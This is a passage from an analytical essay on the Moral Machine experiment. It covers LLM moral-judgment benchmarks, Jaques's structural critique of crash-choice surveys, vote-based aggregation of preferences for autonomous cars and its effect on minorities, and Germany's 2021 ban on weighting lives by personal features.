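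The same confusion can arise when developers train models to give moral verdicts. Delphi, a model trained on crowdworkers' judgements, responds to dilemmas in ways many people find intuitive, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Talat and colleagues (2022) audited Delphi in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* and criticised the idea of automating moral judgement in this way. They wanted machine ethics to focus on actual uses of the technology, with transparency and clear accountability.

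Moral Machine dilemmas have become a common test for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the largest such study here, Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put up to 10,000 dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs for each model and measured its distance from the human players:

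*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²],

where *m* is the model's AMCE for a factor and *h* the players'. Larger models came closer, with a tenfold increase in size cutting the distance by about 21%. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially the small ones.

Takemoto describes this as improving "moral judgment capabilities" and suggests that system designers could use it to weigh computing costs against "ethical reliability". Yet Takemoto also says that the measure refers to players' aggregate preferences and not to "any universal moral standard". A model that ignores age, gender, fitness and status but otherwise matches the players exactly has a distance of √(0.49² + 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35²), or about 0.63. A model that matches the players on everything except status, where it doubles their preference for executives over homeless people, has a distance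 of only 0.35, so it counts as better aligned. But only the first model complies with the rule against weighting lives by personal characteristics in Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, which Paulo and colleagues quote.

Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret, because a model could match the players' average on age either by weighing age against other factors or by answering inconsistently. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in Takemoto's earlier tests, from 2024, large models matched the direction of human preferences but applied them almost without exception. The survey also notes that models' answers vary with the language of the question.

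Using national averages is one response to such variation. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the Moral Machine's country scores to audit language models that control robots. It warns against reading a low rank as indifference. Of 130 countries, Japan had the weakest preference for saving more lives, but Japanese players still spared the larger group much more often than the smaller. LaCroix's objection also applies to national averages, because they are still averages of opinions.

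The lack of a third answer also affects these tests. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused at first to answer such dilemmas. Refusing may be reasonable, but calculating an AMCE requires a choice between the two outcomes. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which uses a different set of dilemmas, lets models answer that both actions are equally valid or that it depends. It reports how often they give those answers but excludes them when ranking the models' preferences.

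Comparing a model's choices with the crowd's can still reveal serious problems. For example, almost everyone would worry about a model that regularly saved pets over people. But agreement with the crowd doesn't establish that a model can reason morally, as Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*. They distinguish predicting a population's judgements from validly deriving a judgement from a moral theory. A model may match the players without having a sound argument for any of its choices, or it may argue correctly from a theory that most players reject and so score badly on agreement. Kierans and colleagues want experts to build datasets that record what each theory implies in particular cases. Researchers could then score a model's answers against a given theory, but they would still have to justify choosing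 that theory for a car.

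## What would happen if the answers became a rule for every car

A choice in the Moral Machine decides the outcome of one imaginary crash. If a manufacturer turned that choice into software, every car running the software would apply it for years. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues that the experiment fails because it ignores this difference. She also makes a narrower complaint about the characters.

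### What the labels leave players to go on

Players know some characters only as a homeless person, a criminal or an executive. Jaques argues that such labels don't show what someone contributes to society. Many homeless people are military veterans. A "criminal" might be a mass murderer or somebody with an old conviction for using marijuana, and a doctor may be an abuser. A complete biography wouldn't be enough either, because the effects of saving someone continue indefinitely. A kind young doctor might one day save the life of a future Hitler. Even if someone could measure social value, she thinks it would be wrong to use it to decide whom to save, because people are moral equals.

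In the supplement to the study, Awad and colleagues sorted characters into three levels of social value. The homeless person and the criminal were low, an ordinary man and woman were neutral, and the executives, doctors and pregnant woman were high. Jaques instead describes a ranking with doctors at the top, businesspeople just below them and criminals at the bottom, and she wrongly lists pregnancy as a separate variable. For the published status effect, the team compared only homeless people with executives, which is two of the 24 possible pairings when there is one person on each side. Her objections to the "criminal" and "doctor" labels therefore don't affect that figure, but her objections to the homeless and executive labels do.

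The team explained that "social value" meant how people commonly perceive the characters, not what they are worth. This fairly answers the charge of measuring worth badly. But Jaques also argues that a game that points out homelessness and offers "basically nothing else to go on" suggests that homelessness matters, so players will choose arbitrarily or from prejudice. The design gives her some support, because every dilemma built to test age, gender, fitness or status had equal numbers of people on both sides, so players could not choose by saving more lives. They could still go by features of the crash, such as whether the car had to swerve, so "basically nothing else" is an exaggeration. Still, most people reject ranking by status when a survey lets them ask for equal treatment, which fits her view that the format brings out prejudice.

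### An algorithm as a policy

For Jaques, the deepest problem is that an algorithm "isn't a person, it's a policy", and removing the labels would not solve it. A programmer who tells cars when to swerve is making a rule, not a single decision as a driver would, and people will adapt to that rule. She proposes structural analysis instead, which means asking what pattern of advantage and disadvantage a rule creates when every car follows it.

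She draws on Elizabeth Anderson's argument that a series of fair transactions can start from a fair position and still end in disaster, so a theory of justice has to assess the whole system of rules. She also draws on Alan Garfinkel, who argues that adding up facts about individuals can't fully explain social facts, because the facts about each person depend on what others do. On a street, for instance, the safest place for one person to walk depends on where everyone else walks and how cars respond to them.

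Jaques applies the method to three rules:

- **Spare children at the expense of the elderly.** In a supermarket car park, children could run about safely while cars veered around them and hit elderly shoppers. Old people would lose access to public places, although they have as much right to go shopping as anyone.
- **Avoid pedestrians in the road, even by swerving onto the pavement.** The pavement would become more dangerous than the road, so everyone would have a reason to walk in the road.
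- **Avoid pedestrians only if they are crossing legally.** This would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. In places like Manhattan, she adds, traffic is so dense that people who never jaywalk may never get across.

She proposes changing the street so that fewer such choices arise. Cities can provide enough well-placed crossings, put up guardrails to stop people crossing elsewhere, and keep sightlines clear. For the collisions that remain, she suggests that the right rule may involve chance, since it seems unfair to decide in advance who will lose in situations that depend so much on luck.

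The car park case bears directly on the players' preference for the young. The other two fit the game less well. The game's pedestrians are always on a crossing, so no player sent a car onto a pavement. Players who favoured lawful pedestrians were choosing which of two groups would die, not telling cars to ignore jaywalkers. Sparing the jaywalkers would have meant killing people who had waited for the signal. Structural analysis may even support these players, because people have less reason to obey a signal that doesn't protect them. Jaques accepts that her method won't always make the right answer obvious.

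### Do her predictions survive if such crashes are rare?

Jaques agrees with the objection that forced choices are extremely rare, but this weakens her own predictions, including that elderly shoppers would avoid car parks. They would have reason to stay away only if cars often had to choose between them and children, and cars in a car park move slowly and can usually stop.

The earlier upper limit was 45,000 forced choices a year if every American car were driverless. Suppose that one in ten of these is between an old person and a younger one, and that one of the two dies. If the cars chose by coin toss, 2,250 old people would die each year. If they always spared the young, 4,500 would. Spread over roughly 60 million Americans aged 65 or older, the additional risk is roughly one in 27,000 a year. A regulator would have to take that seriously, but it probably wouldn't keep many people at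 home. The true number of forced choices may also be far below 45,000.

Her fairness objection is stronger, because the rule would impose the loss on the same group every time it applied, even if that was rarely. Her argument is also stronger for the small risks that cars distribute on every journey. If cars passing between children and old people always gave the children more room, this might happen millions of times a day, and old people could well change where they walked.

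### Asking people about rules

This argument is compatible with surveys. Bigman and Gray had already asked people how to program cars in general, but without describing the consequences of each rule. A survey closer to Jaques's approach could show how many passengers, cyclists, and young and old pedestrians would die in a year under each rule, and let people choose safer crossings instead. Jaques ends by asking whether someone could turn structural questions into a game, and says she is working on it. The designers of such a survey would need forecasts of how people would react to each rule, and public opinion can't supply them.

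Her argument is weaker against using the data only to inform policymakers. Awad and colleagues want regulators to be ready for the backlash when a car sacrifices a child. People usually hear about crashes one at a time, so asking about a single crash is a sensible way to study that reaction. The argument is much stronger against using the answers as "building blocks" for machine ethics, and three of the study's authors had already helped to design a system that uses answers this way.

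### A voting system for cars

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues developed that system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They realised that the Moral Machine data could serve "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions". A car would use the system only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

They used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million players. They described each outcome by a list *x* of 23 numbers: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the twenty characters, and how many there are in total. Each player gets a list *β* of 23 weights, and an outcome's score for that player is

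*β*·*x* = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*₂₃*x*₂₃.

The software finds the weights that make each player's choices most likely, assuming that people usually pick the outcome with the higher score. It then averages the weights of all players in advance, because a car would not have time to run 1.3 million separate models in an emergency. When an emergency happens, the car uses the average weights to score each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest score.

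Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, if the average weights represent society's preferences, many common voting rules accept the same winner, so people don't have to agree on which rule to use. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the average weights gave the same result as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

By these figures, averaging loses little of the information in the individual models, but the models themselves may be poor. Players gave about 14 answers each. In a simulation with only ten features, 30 answers per voter produced the right winner in just 84.3% of tests. The researchers acknowledged the problem and pointed to later work that improves the estimates by pooling data across players. They also described a similar system for a Pittsburgh food charity, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff voted. Many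 answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted roughly 90% of their choices. The method is easier to defend there, because the voters knew the work and had a stake in it. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the approach and mentions kidney exchanges and judicial deliberation as possible uses.

In a rule for cars, the labels that Jaques criticised become part of the calculation, since the homeless person and the criminal each have a weight. Averaging also gives people no effective way to vote for equality. Suppose 85 of 100 voters want the car to ignore status and so weight executives and homeless people equally, while the other 15 favour executives. The average then slightly favours executives. The car would save the executive whenever the two outcomes were otherwise alike, because the highest score wins however small the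 margin. The 85 would lose every time, because the system treats their wish for equality as no preference. These proportions are close to what Bigman and Gray found for status.

### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what happens when two groups have conflicting preferences. In their model, everyone in a group has the same weights, and all weight vectors have length 1. With two features, each group's weights form an arrow on a flat surface, and the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If cases are spread evenly over all directions, groups whose arrows are 90 degrees apart disagree on half of the cases.

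Take a minority of 30%. Let the majority's arrow be (1, 0) and the minority's (0, 1), so that they are 90 degrees apart. The average is

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3),

which points 23.2 degrees away from the majority's arrow. The minority's share of the disputed cases is this angle divided by the angle between the groups: 23.2/90, or about 26%.

If the groups are 150 degrees apart, the minority's arrow is (−0.87, 0.5) and the average is about (0.44, 0.15), which points only 18.8 degrees away from the majority's arrow. The minority therefore gets its way in 18.8/150, or 12.5%, of disputed cases. The groups also disagree more often, in five cases out of six. The minority loses 37% of all cases when the groups are 90 degrees apart and 73% when they are 150 degrees apart.

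Feffer and colleagues show that this pattern is general. Even if everyone answers truthfully, the minority wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the two groups disagree more. Whether this is unfair depends on the comparison, because averaging is still more generous to the minority than a separate vote on each case, in which the majority would win every dispute.

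This advantage disappears if people answer strategically. In the 90-degree example, the majority could report (0.90, −0.43) instead of its true weights, exaggerating its opposition to what the minority wants. The average becomes

0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.63, 0),

which points exactly where the majority wanted. The minority can't improve its position by changing its own report. Game theorists call such a situation, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone, a Nash equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever one exists in this model (without randomised reports), the majority wins every dispute. For a minority with share *α*, it exists if the angle between the groups is below

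180° − arcsin(*α*/(1 − *α*)).

For a 30% minority, the limit is 154.6 degrees, so the majority would win every dispute in both examples. Above the limit, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

The strategic result has little bearing on the existing data, because players clicked on pictures and had no reason to think they were setting a rule. It would matter if a regulator announced that the next survey would decide how cars behave. The result for truthful voters holds without such an announcement, but it relies on two uniform groups, evenly spread cases, and weights of the same length for everyone. In the system Noothigattu and colleagues describe, however, players who answer more consistently can get larger weights, and so more influence.

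Feffer and colleagues considered other ways of combining preferences. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is truthful. Another method is to apply one randomly chosen person's preferences to everyone. This gives the minority a proportional chance of deciding and gives nobody a reason to lie, but one bigot's preferences could end up governing every car. Jaques suggests using chance to choose between possible victims rather than between voters. Feffer and colleagues conclude that better voting methods can't by themselves reconcile conflicting values, and that people also need ways to debate them.

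### Rights as a limit on majorities

Human rights law protects minorities regardless of how anyone counts votes. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and forbids discrimination in that protection on grounds such as sex, race, property or birth. Some critics of the Moral Machine conclude that no government could approve cars that always sacrifice the old, or always the young, even if most citizens wanted them.

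They add that a survey would give a manufacturer a poor defence against a negligence claim. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done. The UK Supreme Court has held that this is a legal standard, so courts must not take evidence of what actual people would do.

The argument from rights is strongest against ranking people by sex or wealth. It is weaker against ranking by age, because states treat people differently by age for many purposes and the Convention's list doesn't name age, although the list is open-ended. An equal right to life also doesn't settle whether a car should save five people or one, because a rule about numbers doesn't single out any kind of person.

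A ranking can also insult the people at the bottom, even if cars rarely apply it. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) notes in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that if the law allowed algorithms to decide who lives and who dies, people could take this as approval of the idea that human lives are unequal in value.

Germany made the ban on personal features binding in a 2021 law on cars that drive without a human driver in approved areas. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), requires these cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If every option endangers human lives, the system may not give those lives any further weighting by personal features. A car that doesn't meet these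 requirements can't get an operating permit.

The government gave age, gender, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal features. It based the ban on human dignity and the right to life in the German constitution, and on the Ethics Commission's recommendations. It chose a general rule because it thought any attempt to settle particular dilemmas in advance would leave gaps.

German law matches the Moral Machine players' preference for saving humans over pets. It rules out following their preferences on age, gender and fitness, and almost certainly on status, which the government's examples don't mention. It leaves open the other four of the experiment's nine factors, namely whether a car may save the larger group, favour pedestrians over passengers, prefer people who obey the signal, or avoid swerving. Majority opinion on those four could still influence German policy without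 conflicting with the ban.

The law also allows the kind of remedy that Jaques prefers. Local authorities must approve the area where a driverless car operates, and according to the Bundestag document, they may have to exclude places where the car can't follow the traffic rules, such as level crossings without barriers.
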